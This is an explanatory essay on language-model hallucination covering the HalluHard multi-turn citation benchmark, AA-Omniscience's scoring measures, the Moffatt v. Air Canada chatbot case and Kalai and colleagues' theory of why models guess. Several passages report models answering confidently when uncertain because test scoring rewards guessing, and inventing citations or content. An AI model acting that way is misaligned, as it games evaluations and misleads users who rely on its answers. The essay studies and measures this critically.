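Wrong deadlines and wrong advice on how to challenge a decision appeared together 2.82 times as often as expected by chance (a lift of 2.82). For example, if the first appeared in 10 per cent of attempts and the second in 20 per cent, both would appear in 2 per cent of attempts by chance, but in about 5.6 per cent with this lift.

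A factual error could lead to a wrong recommendation. Suppose a client in China asks about appealing a civil judgment 12 days after receiving it. The time limit is 15 days, but the agent puts it at 10, concludes that the client is too late and recommends applying for a retrial instead. Correcting only the deadline in the agent's report would still leave the client with the wrong advice and only three days to appeal.

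## Conversations in which a chatbot must cite its sources

A wrong deadline can spread through a conversation, as it can through a legal agent's report, because a chatbot receives the whole exchange so far, including its own mistakes, as input before each reply. If the chatbot has to cite a source for every claim, the user can check those claims, and researchers can measure how often the sources support them. Early research on this question used a simpler setup where the speaker received the source text in advance.

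### Training conversations full of unsupported replies

Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset from 2018, contains written conversations between people recruited online. In each conversation, one person, the "wizard", sees a relevant passage averaging 27 words at each turn and is supposed to use it when replying. Developers used such conversations to train chatbots to answer from a text.

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) checked whether the human replies kept to the passages. Two linguists sorted 200 replies into five categories. The examples below are invented and assume that the passage reads "Huskies are sled dogs from the Arctic".

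| Category | Meaning | Example | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The passage supports the whole reply | "They're Arctic dogs that pull sleds." | 24.1% |
| Partial hallucination | The passage supports only part of the reply | "They pull sleds, and mine eats shoes." | 42.3% |
| Hallucination | The passage does not support the reply | "I've always wanted a dog." | 19.7% |
| Uncooperative | The passage supports the reply, but the reply is misleading or does not fit the conversation | Asked whether huskies like children: "Huskies are sled dogs from the Arctic." | 8.5% |
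| Generic | The reply has no factual content | "Sounds good." | about 5% |

In total, 62.0 per cent of the replies contained something unsupported. The figures for two similar datasets, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, were 66.5 and 63.9 per cent. Four crowd workers sorted a larger sample of 4,000 Wizard of Wikipedia replies and found unsupported content in 74.4 per cent of them.

Dziri and colleagues counted anything that the passage did not support as a hallucination, including true facts and personal opinions, so a hallucinated reply was not necessarily false. In all three datasets, more than half of the hallucinations were "disclosures", in which speakers shared their own feelings, views or experiences. That is normal when two people chat, but a chatbot trained on such replies learns to claim experiences it has not had, such as owning a dog.

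The researchers then trained three models on each dataset, and the same linguists judged 200 replies from each. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced unsupported material in 81.2 per cent of its Wizard of Wikipedia replies, 19 percentage points more than in the human replies it was trained on. On the other two datasets, the gap was about 15 points. CTRL, which used special tokens to steer GPT-2 towards objective, supported statements, reduced the rate on Wizard of Wikipedia to 36.0 per cent. However, 42.0 per cent of its replies were uncooperative, mostly because it copied large parts of the passage whether or not they answered the other speaker.

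Dziri and colleagues conclude that models amplify the hallucinations in their training data. The evidence is strong for GPT-2 but weaker for the other two models, DoHA and CTRL. With samples of 200, a difference of less than about nine points could easily be chance. DoHA differed from the human rate by more than that on only one dataset, and CTRL was within two points of the human rate on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat.

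The researchers suggest several causes but did not test them. One is that a model in training always continues text written by people, but in use it continues its own text. After one error, it is continuing a kind of text it never saw in training, which makes further errors more likely.

### How HalluHard works

These models are tiny by current standards, and today's chatbots usually have to find or remember their own sources. *HalluHard*, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, tests them under those conditions. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming.

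Most of the legal questions come from the set that Magesh and colleagues used to test legal research tools. In one, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse, and a witness would testify that the night before the attack, the mechanic announced a trip to a city 1,000 miles away. The model must decide whether the testimony is admissible. The research questions are based on the abstracts of papers published by 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30. The medical questions are based on published guidelines, such as those from NICE, which issues them in England.

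A second language model plays the user. After each of the tested model's first two replies, it reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question, so the tested model gives three replies in all. Except in programming, every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

The judge is a program built around another model, GPT-5-mini. It first extracts the claims that have citations. For each one, it searches the web up to five times, stopping early if it has enough evidence, and downloads the full text of promising sources, including PDFs. It then selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and checks whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check.

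A sample conversation on the project's website shows why the second question matters. The user asks what hallucination means, then asks for a simple test of it. The chatbot recommends SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and cites the right paper with the right details. But it adds that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", which is a content-grounding failure because the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

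For law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate is

*H* = 100% × (hallucinated claims) / (extracted and verifiable claims).

Programming answers rarely cite sources, and a function that looks invented may be one that the answer itself defines a few lines earlier. The judge therefore reads each answer as a whole. It looks for packages that do not exist, imports that do not work and calls to imaginary functions, such as `pandas.read_jsonl`, which the pandas library does not have. A single such error makes the whole answer hallucinated:

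*H* = 100% × (hallucinated responses) / (all responses).

### How reliable the judge is

Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took them about ten hours. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0 per cent of decisions about references and 87.9 per cent of decisions about content. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 93.5 and 92.5 per cent respectively. A consensus is easier to match than one person's verdicts, so the judge's higher figure for references does not show that it is better than a person.

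SAFE, an older automatic judge, matched the human judgements on 81.8 per cent of content decisions. It uses only the short extracts from search results. It rejected a correct claim about how hypothetical particles called leptoquarks affect rare decays, because the extracts from the cited review were not detailed enough. The new judge downloaded the review and found the passage that supported the claim.

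The new judge is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It failed one genuine physics reference because the citation gave the pages as 637–644 and the publisher's record gave 637–645. In a legal case about the brand name "Fish-Fri", it accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that the court had never stated. A person who reviewed 100 of the judge's legal decisions agreed with 94 per cent on references and 86 per cent on content. The reviewer was checking verdicts the judge had already given, which probably made agreement more likely.

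When the judge errs in both directions, good models look worse than they are and bad ones look better. Suppose it gets 12 per cent of claims wrong, whether or not the source supports them. If 23 of 100 claims were hallucinated, it would flag about 20 of those and 9 of the 77 sound ones, and so measure a rate of about 29 per cent. If 95 were hallucinated, it would measure about 84 per cent. These two measured rates are close to those for Claude Opus 4.5 on research questions with and without web search, so the true benefit of search may be larger than the measured one.

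### What web search changes

Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without search. The table gives the models' hallucination rates. The average weights the four subjects equally, even though the programming rates are calculated over whole answers.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
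| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average rate, from 60.0 to 30.2 per cent, with nearly all of the improvement in research and medicine. The two small increases, for GPT-5.2 in law and Claude in programming, could be due to chance. Surprisingly, search did not help GPT-5.2 with law, even though American court decisions are widely available online. One possible reason is that court opinions are long and describe arguments the judges rejected, which also misled the legal research tools.

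On research questions, search cut GPT-5.2's reference failures from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent of claims. Its content-grounding failures fell by a much smaller proportion, from 73.8 to 51.6 per cent. With search, Claude's reference failures fell from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent and its content-grounding failures from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent.

These two kinds of failure overlap, because the judge's instructions treat a claim with a bad reference as unsupported too. Subtracting the reference failures from the total hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a sound reference for something it does not support:

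| Research questions | Bad reference | Sound reference, unsupported claim | Sound reference, supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2's bad references but left the share of claims in the middle column almost unchanged. GPT-5.2 did use its real sources somewhat better with search. Among claims with a sound reference, the share that were unsupported fell from 66 to 49 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 74 to 24 per cent for Claude.

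Fan and colleagues suggest that the models differ partly because they cite different kinds of sources. Claude more often cited encyclopaedias and similar pages, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so they may have had only an abstract or a short extract. The judge could read the whole paper. If this explanation is right, part of GPT-5.2's problem is access, which developers can fix by giving the model a PDF reader. Claude's lower rate would then reflect easier sources as well as more careful use of them.

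Even without search, models got references right far more often than content. The researchers think this is because a paper's title appears all over the web, in other papers' reference lists and on index pages, whereas its detailed findings may appear only in the paper itself. A model can therefore learn that a paper exists and roughly what it is about, and then make up plausible findings.

The judge's strictness also raises the hallucination rates, because a claim fails if the source supports only part of it. Suppose a chatbot writes, in a made-up example, "The trial enrolled 400 adults and found that the drug halved migraines within a month". If the cited paper reports everything except the one-month time frame, the whole claim counts as hallucinated. That error would not badly mislead a reader who wanted to know whether the drug works, but it might mislead a doctor deciding when to review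 a patient's treatment.

### Model size and reasoning

More capable models hallucinated less. Without search, the average hallucination rate fell from 85.1 per cent for GPT-5-nano, the smallest of its family, to 71.8 for the full GPT-5 and 58.8 for its successor GPT-5.2. The Claude and Gemini families showed the same pattern. All the models date from August to December 2025, so current ones would probably do better on the same questions.

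In programming, the models were usually most reliable in Python, by far the most widely used of the four languages tested. GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7 per cent of its Python answers but in more than 60 per cent of those in Scala and Elixir.

Letting a model reason before it answers had mixed effects. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4 per cent with no reasoning, 28.8 with a little, 33.5 with a medium amount and 25.7 with a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45 per cent at every setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better overall than its ordinary one.

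Extra reasoning also tends to make answers longer and more detailed. Claude cited 734 different sources at its lowest reasoning setting and 1,073 at its highest. A user who turns up the reasoning could therefore get more errors in each answer even though the published error rate has not changed.

### Mistakes that carry over to later turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose from the first reply to the third. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes.

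Suppose a chatbot supports a point about hearsay with an invented case, "Harker v. Dunmore", and the user asks how later courts have applied it. The name is now in the chatbot's input, in both its own reply and the user's question, which makes the chatbot much more likely to repeat it. The most natural continuation is an account of later decisions that followed Harker, which adds several more false claims to the first. The chatbot could instead admit that it cannot find the case, but nothing in the conversation so far prompts it to do so.

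The researchers looked for direct evidence by counting how many incorrect references from the first reply appeared again later, using the research questions:

| Model | Incorrect references | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
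| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Models repeat some of their bad references, but most never come back, so repetition is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Mistakes can also carry over in ways this count would miss, for example when a model stops citing an invented case but keeps the rule it attributed to that case.

The rise could also come from the questions becoming more obscure. In the legal conversations, the simulated user is instructed to ask a specific follow-up about precedents, cases or principles. A first question about whether testimony is admissible can be answered from a textbook rule, but a third question about how one appeals court has treated an exception to that rule requires much more obscure knowledge. The model might get that question wrong even in a fresh conversation.

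A fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the follow-up question the same but replacing the model's first reply with a corrected version. If the error rate in the second reply dropped, the earlier mistakes would be responsible, and if it stayed the same, the harder question would be. Carried-over errors are a well-founded explanation for some of the rise, but *HalluHard* does not include this comparison, so nobody knows how much they explain.

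In programming conversations, by contrast, later turns had fewer hallucinated answers. According to Fan and colleagues, these conversations start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function or handling one unusual input. A broad request lets the model choose among many libraries, some of which it may get partly wrong or make up. By the third turn, it is usually working on code already in the conversation.

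Narrower questions therefore seem to have opposite effects in the two settings, because they require more facts from outside the conversation in law and fewer in programming. Measuring the rate per response may also contribute, since this penalises long answers. If later answers are shorter, that alone would lower the rate.

Despite the programming result, models may still build on their mistakes when they write code. A nonexistent package in the first answer could still appear in the third. But a programmer who runs the code gets an error message straight away and can paste it into the chat to ask for a correction. The simulated users in *HalluHard* cannot run code, so real programming conversations may improve faster than the simulated ones did.

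### Simulated users and sampled claims

Simulated users make it possible to run thousands of conversations, but they behave differently from many real users. The simulated user here is told to keep an engaging conversation going, but is not asked to open links, report missing cases or challenge doubtful claims. A real user who did those things might stop an error from spreading. Others might make it worse by adding a false assumption or by asking for more cases when the first ones are invented, as Schwartz did with ChatGPT. The measured rise over three turns could therefore be too high or too low for ordinary conversations, many of which are much longer.

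The questions are also harder than everyday ones, because Fan and colleagues favoured specialised subjects and obscure sources to keep the test difficult for models with web search. The 30 per cent error rate is therefore unlikely to apply to simple requests, such as asking a chatbot for the boiling point of water and a reference.

To limit costs, the researchers used 100 of the 250 questions in each of law, research and medicine, and sampled up to five claims from each reply, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per subject. If the claims were independent, a measured rate of 30 per cent would have a margin of error of about 2 points either way. But claims in the same conversation often rely on the same source and are wrong together. If the claims in each conversation were always all right or all wrong, there would be only 100 independent observations and the margin would be about 9 points. The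 true margin lies between these two figures. The large effects of search on research and medicine hold with either margin, but small differences between models could be due to chance.

Sampling five claims stops long answers from dominating the results, but it also hides how many errors a reader meets. The ten answers that the postgraduates checked contained about 12 claims each. At Claude's rate of 29.6 per cent with search, an answer of that length would have between three and four hallucinated claims on average. It would get the same score as an answer with only five claims, which would have one or two.

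The choice of which claims to extract matters even more, because the judge assesses only claims with a citation, and in the legal test it also skips expressions of doubt. An answer with two correct cited claims and eight false uncited ones would have a hallucination rate of zero. The instruction to cite everything should make such answers rare, but some models follow instructions less well than others, and one that cites sparingly could look more reliable than it is. Reporting the share of factual claims that had a citation would help readers judge whether this had happened.

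The rate also doesn't measure whether an answer is useful. A model could score well by making a few safe statements and leaving out the exception the user needed to know about. Fan and colleagues rightly argue that a fixed number of claims per answer makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't discourage a model from sticking to easy claims.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Outside such tests, people act on what a chatbot tells them, often without opening the link. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight after his grandmother died. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, describes how a chatbot on the airline's website suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare after booking. He bought a ticket, and Air Canada employees later told him that the airline did not allow retroactive applications.

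Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt to submit a refund form within 90 days of the date his ticket was issued, according to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*. In the same message, the words "bereavement fares" linked to Air Canada's page on the subject, which excluded retroactive claims. Moffatt did not open the link. The chatbot's answer contradicted the real, relevant source it linked to, which makes this a clear content-grounding failure.

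The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Thompson (2024) explains in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that the airline owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, which McMillan's *A Word of Caution* describes as the difference between what he had paid and the bereavement fare.

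McMillan points out that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all, so we don't know whether a language model wrote the answer. Moffatt used the chatbot in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may well have been an older kind of program that chose from prepared replies. The case is therefore weak evidence about how often language models make this mistake, but better evidence about how a customer treats a link and who pays when the linked page contradicts the answer.

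Judge Castel expected the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* to check what ChatGPT gave them. But according to Business Law Today's summary of the tribunal's ruling, a customer does not have to check one part of a company's website against another. The ruling, also according to the article, is a tribunal's decision and not a court's. If courts elsewhere adopt this reasoning, a company could not protect itself simply by having its chatbot link to the correct policy. It would have to make sure that the chatbot's answer matched the linked page.

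## Factual questions answered from memory

A model that answers from its parameters alone gives the user no source to check, whereas the airline chatbot's answer to Jake Moffatt came with a link he could have opened. When a model working from memory lacks a fact, it can only guess or decline to answer. Researchers study this choice with tests made up of short questions that each have a single correct answer. One is AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025 and revised in October 2026.

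### How AA-Omniscience works

A program built on GPT-5 wrote the original 6,000 questions for *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It took facts from authoritative sources, such as a software library's documentation, and turned each into a question with a short, exact answer. It then repaired or discarded questions that were ambiguous or depended too much on one document. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program changed it to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because knowing Python would not help answer it.

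The program also tries each question on models from several developers to make sure the final set is hard. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and another asks which Arkansas county contained a 79-acre farm in a 1963 court case. Error rates on such questions will be much higher than on the questions people usually ask a chatbot.

The tested model gets no documents or search tool. It is instructed to give only the answer and to say if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A judge model then sorts each response into one of four classes. For the coal coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted.

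Some of these boundaries are debatable. The judge's instructions count "1.5" as incorrect when the right answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library, although it would mislead few programmers. They also count a response as not attempted if it admits ignorance but offers two possible names, even when one of them is right.

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

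### Three measures of the same answers

Suppose a model gives *c* correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect answers, and declines to answer *a* questions, so that *n* = *c* + *p* + *i* + *a*. Artificial Analysis reports three measures:

- Accuracy = *c* / *n*
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *n*
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of non-correct responses in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. It is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong, which is usually much smaller because its denominator includes the correct answers.

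Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, illustrates the difference. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it attempted 93.4 per cent of the questions in the original version, with an accuracy of 67.2 per cent and a hallucination rate of 72.6 per cent. Out of every 1,000 questions, it therefore answered 672 correctly and 238 wrongly, which is 72.6 per cent of the 328 it did not get right. The other 24 of its 934 attempted answers were partially correct, and it declined 66 questions. Subtracting the 23.8 per cent it got wrong from the 67.2 per cent it got right gives a net score of 43.4, which Artificial Analysis listed as 43.

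Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only 4 per cent on the new version of the benchmark, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It therefore answered at most about 4 per cent of the questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. A model with that rate could match Fable 5.1's net score of 0.434 while answering far fewer questions correctly. Its accuracy *x* would have to satisfy *x* − 0.04(1 − *x*) = 0.434, which gives 45.6 per cent.

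| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Hypothetical model with Argon's hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.2% | 45.6% |
| Wrong | 23.8% | 2.2% |
| Partially correct or declined | 9.0% | 52.2% |
| Hallucination rate | 72.6% | 4% |
| Net score | 43.4 | 43.4 |

Users most want to know how likely an answer is to be wrong, which neither the net score nor the hallucination rate shows directly. Excluding declined questions and partial answers, this probability is 26 per cent for Fable 5.1 and about 5 per cent for the hypothetical model.

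Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads version 1.1, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 per cent. The 12-point difference means that about 12 per cent of its responses were wrong. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the 21 per cent of responses that were not correct, was therefore about 57 per cent (rounding in the published figures could move this by about six points). Some of its answers may come from an older Claude model, because Anthropic passes on requests that its safety system flags. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5, this happened in about 8 per cent of tasks across all its tests, mostly on scientific questions.

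Even specialist publications can get the denominator of the hallucination rate wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by all answers. It reports 54 per cent accuracy and an 88 per cent hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which by that definition would add up to 142 per cent of answers. The right denominator is the 46 per cent of responses that were not correct. Incorrect answers were 88 per cent of those, or about 40 per cent of all responses, which fits the net score of 13 the article also reports.

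The hallucination rate can also rise when a model makes no additional errors. Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly and 200 incorrectly, and declines 400, for a rate of 33 per cent. Its successor correctly answers 200 of the questions the first model declined and still gives 200 wrong answers. Its rate is 50 per cent, because the 200 wrong answers are now divided by 400 wrong or declined responses instead of 600.

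This has an odd effect on Artificial Analysis' main ranking, the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10 per cent and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5 per cent. Fable 5.2's results add about 10.0 points to its index score. If it learned the answer to every question that it had declined or answered only partially, it would be right 88 per cent of the time and wrong 12 per cent, but its hallucination rate would be 100 per cent and its results would add only 8.8 points. Its net score, by contrast, would rise from 67 to 76.

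In real models, a rising hallucination rate often comes with more wrong answers. Claude Opus 5 was seven percentage points more accurate than its predecessor, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50 per cent, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes to the model answering more often when uncertain. Because its accuracy was still below Fable 5's 65.4 per cent, these changes imply that the share of questions it answered wrongly also rose by about two percentage points or more.

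### Why rare facts produce errors

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The researchers explain such errors in two steps, one for each stage of training.

Their account of pre-training starts from a simpler task, which is to sort statements into true and false. A language model can do this, since anyone can take the probability it gives to a statement and count the statement as true if the probability is above some cut-off. If the model cannot tell a person's real birthday from the 364 other dates in this way, it has no means of producing only the real one. For a base model, meaning one that has been through pre-training only, they prove that

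error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*.

Here |*V*| is the number of valid responses and |*E*| is the number of plausible wrong ones. For birthdays the ratio of |*V*| to |*E*| is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates. The last term, *δ*, measures how badly calibrated the model is. Weather forecasters are well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when they forecast a 30 per cent chance, and *δ* measures departure from a weaker form of this calibration. Pre-training keeps *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could predict its training text better after a simple adjustment to its probabilities.

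Base models state false facts partly because they predict text well. In training text, a date nearly always follows the words "was born on", rather than an admission of ignorance. A base model that predicts such text well will also give a date, whether or not it has learned the right one.

The paper estimates how often this goes wrong by building on a result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which uses a statistical method from Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. Turing's method estimates a 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent, chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the notebook. Many single sightings suggest that many species are still unrecorded.

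If 20 per cent of the birthday statements in a base model's training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary, then about 20 per cent of birthday questions drawn from the same population will concern people whose birthdays never appeared. The model can only guess at those, and a random guess is wrong 364 times in 365, so it should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong.

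The theorem uses the facts seen once to estimate how many facts the training text left out. The model need not get the facts seen once wrong, and could in principle memorise them all. Real models learn rare facts poorly, as the tests with obscure papers showed, so their errors will usually exceed the theorem's minimum.

The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2 / |*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − *δ*,

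where *s* is the share of facts seen once and *N* the number of training examples. With *s* at 20 per cent and a billion examples, the two middle terms take away about half a percentage point each, which leaves a minimum of 19 per cent for a well-calibrated model. With only a million examples they take away about 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum drops below 8 per cent. The theorem therefore puts useful limits only on kinds of fact that appear in very large numbers.

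It also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has a single correct wording, and that the answers follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors in the text or several possible wordings would only make the problem worse. Patterns, however, can help a model that has never read about the Arkansas farm, since it might still guess the county better than chance from the names of the parties or the judge. Birthdays come close to meeting these assumptions, but many of the facts in AA-Omniscience do not.

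### When a guess pays

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer, but tests that score answers only as right or wrong reward guessing, as explained in the first section. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a judge model scores answers from 1 to 10, and it might still rate an admission of ignorance below a decent answer that contains a hallucination.

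"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that adding a few hallucination tests would change little as long as the tests that developers compete on keep penalising abstention. It proposes that these existing tests state a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t* / (1 − *t*) points.

To see why this works, suppose a model has a probability *q* of being right. Answering beats abstaining if the expected score is above zero:

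*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t* / (1 − *t*) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *q*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *q*)*t*. The term *qt* cancels from both sides, which leaves *q* > *t*. The model should answer exactly when it is more confident than the stated threshold.

For a model that is 60 per cent sure of an answer, the best choice depends on the threshold:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
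|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

(The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

AA-Omniscience's net score deducts one point for a wrong answer, so answering improves a model's expected score only when it is more than 50 per cent sure. The instructions omit this threshold and state only that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. A cautious model could reasonably treat that as a reason to answer only when it is 90 per cent sure, so some of the difference between models may come from how they interpret the instruction. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because no single way of answering is best without it.

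The penalty also determines which model scores higher. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 leads the hypothetical model in the earlier table by 67 to 46. With a penalty of 1 they are level, and with a penalty of 3 Fable 5.1 trails by −4 to 39, although it might well decline to answer more often if told about the heavier penalty.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, encourages more guessing than AA-Omniscience does. One of its measures, the F-score, combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted questions. With *c* correct answers out of *n* questions and *m* attempts, *F* = 2*c* / (*n* + *m*). One more attempt raises this score whenever the chance of being right is above *F* / 2, so a model with an F-score of 0.7 gains by guessing whenever it has more than a 35 per cent chance of being right. Fable 5.1 would score about 0.70 on this measure and the hypothetical model about 0.62,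 despite their equal net scores.

A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model guesses too much. Under AA-Omniscience's net score, a perfectly calibrated model that is 60 per cent sure of its answer to each of 100 questions should answer all of them. It would get about 60 right and 40 wrong, for a net score of about 20. None of its non-correct responses would be an abstention, so its hallucination rate would be 100 per cent.

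A negative net score is much better evidence of excessive guessing, because the model would have scored higher by declining every question. *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) reported at its release that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-5 was right 39 per cent of the time and wrong about 49 per cent. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, at only 4.8.

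A model that refused every question would have ranked fourth of the 36. Jackson and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the measure and suggest halving the penalty, which would lower the break-even confidence from one half to one third. But the result also shows that nearly all the models of the time answered many questions they had less than an even chance of getting right, despite being explicitly invited to decline.

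The best recent models mostly meet this standard. Per 1,000 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 18 more correct answers and 18 more wrong ones than Fable 5, much as if it had attempted 36 more questions and got half of them right. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, those gains and losses cancel out.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala's bound on hallucination applies only to calibrated models, although many writers have concluded that language models will always hallucinate, and the title of the paper seems to support that conclusion. Kalai and colleagues now state that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample to the broader claim is a program with a database of answers and a calculator. It never hallucinates, because it answers the questions in its database, does well-formed sums and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

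Such a program settles the logical point but would be a poor chatbot. Answering a wide range of questions without ever making anything up is harder, and theoretical work that Kalai and colleagues cite suggests that a model can't do it. For many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

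A more practical obstacle is deciding which questions a model should decline. The model's confidence is an imperfect guide, and a familiar name can prompt an answer even when the model hasn't learned the relevant fact, as happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even a perfectly calibrated model that answers only when it is at least 90 per cent sure will get about one in ten of its least certain answers wrong. Any model that answers without complete certainty will therefore sometimes hallucinate, though no theorem determines how often.

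High hallucination rates are probably avoidable, since current models differ so widely. In version 1.1, Argon's rate is 4 per cent and Fable 5.2's is around 57 per cent. Google's own models have also changed greatly over time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered about 40 per cent of all questions wrongly in the original version, while Argon's figure in the new version cannot be much above 4 per cent. The two versions contain different questions, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Argon did not become less capable in other ways. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) places it level with GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, partly because of its lower hallucination rate.

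Size doesn't explain the spread either. Among models with published parameter counts, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones knew more facts but did not consistently hallucinate less. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got only 16 per cent of the questions right in 2025, yet its hallucination rate of 26 per cent was among the lowest. In Naser's audit, the same model invented more references than most. Naser's prompt required at least eight references, while AA-Omniscience invites the model to decline. The contrast suggests that a model's behaviour when it lacks knowledge depends heavily on what the request allows.

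This evidence supports Kalai and colleagues' argument that training can change how readily models guess, but it is weaker support for their claim that test scoring caused the guessing. Developers may also have trained models to guess because raters prefer confident answers or because users complain about refusals. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with ordinary grading and one with penalties for wrong answers, and compare how often they decline to answer. The rise of Argon is at least consistent with the claim about scoring, because Artificial Analysis has given abstention some weight in a ranking that developers care about, which is roughly what Kalai and colleagues asked for.

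### What search changes

The answers to most of these questions are written down somewhere, so a search tool should help a great deal. Search also changes SimpleQA from a test of what a model remembers into one that mostly measures whether the model can find the right page and copy the answer. The same is true of SimpleQA Verified, a version from which Google researchers removed faulty and repetitive questions. A score on either test means little unless the developer states whether the model could search. AA-Omniscience avoids this ambiguity by never allowing tools.

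Search works less well when no single page contains the answer. This is one reason models with search still made many errors in *HalluHard*, whose questions often required reading and interpreting long documents. Kalai and colleagues add that search does not remove the incentive to guess. If the search for the Arkansas farm finds nothing, a model under right-or-wrong grading still gains by guessing a county.

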